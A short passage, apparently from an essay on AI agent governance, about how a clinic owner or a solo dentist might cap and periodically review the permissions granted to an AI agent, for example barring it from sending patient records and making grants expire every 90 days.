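The ceiling would be a stronger check if someone else set it. The clinic's owner could decide that the agent may never send patients' records, and let the manager choose any setting within that limit. The owner could also make the grant expire every 90 days and compare the agent's current authority with what he first approved. This would take perhaps half an hour each time and give him a reason to learn what the agent had been doing. Otherwise, he might find out only after a patient complained.

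A dentist who works alone has nobody else to review the permissions she gives an AI agent. Her vendor could set a cautious default limit and make her wait a day before raising it, but it would then be asking her to use its product less freely than she wanted.
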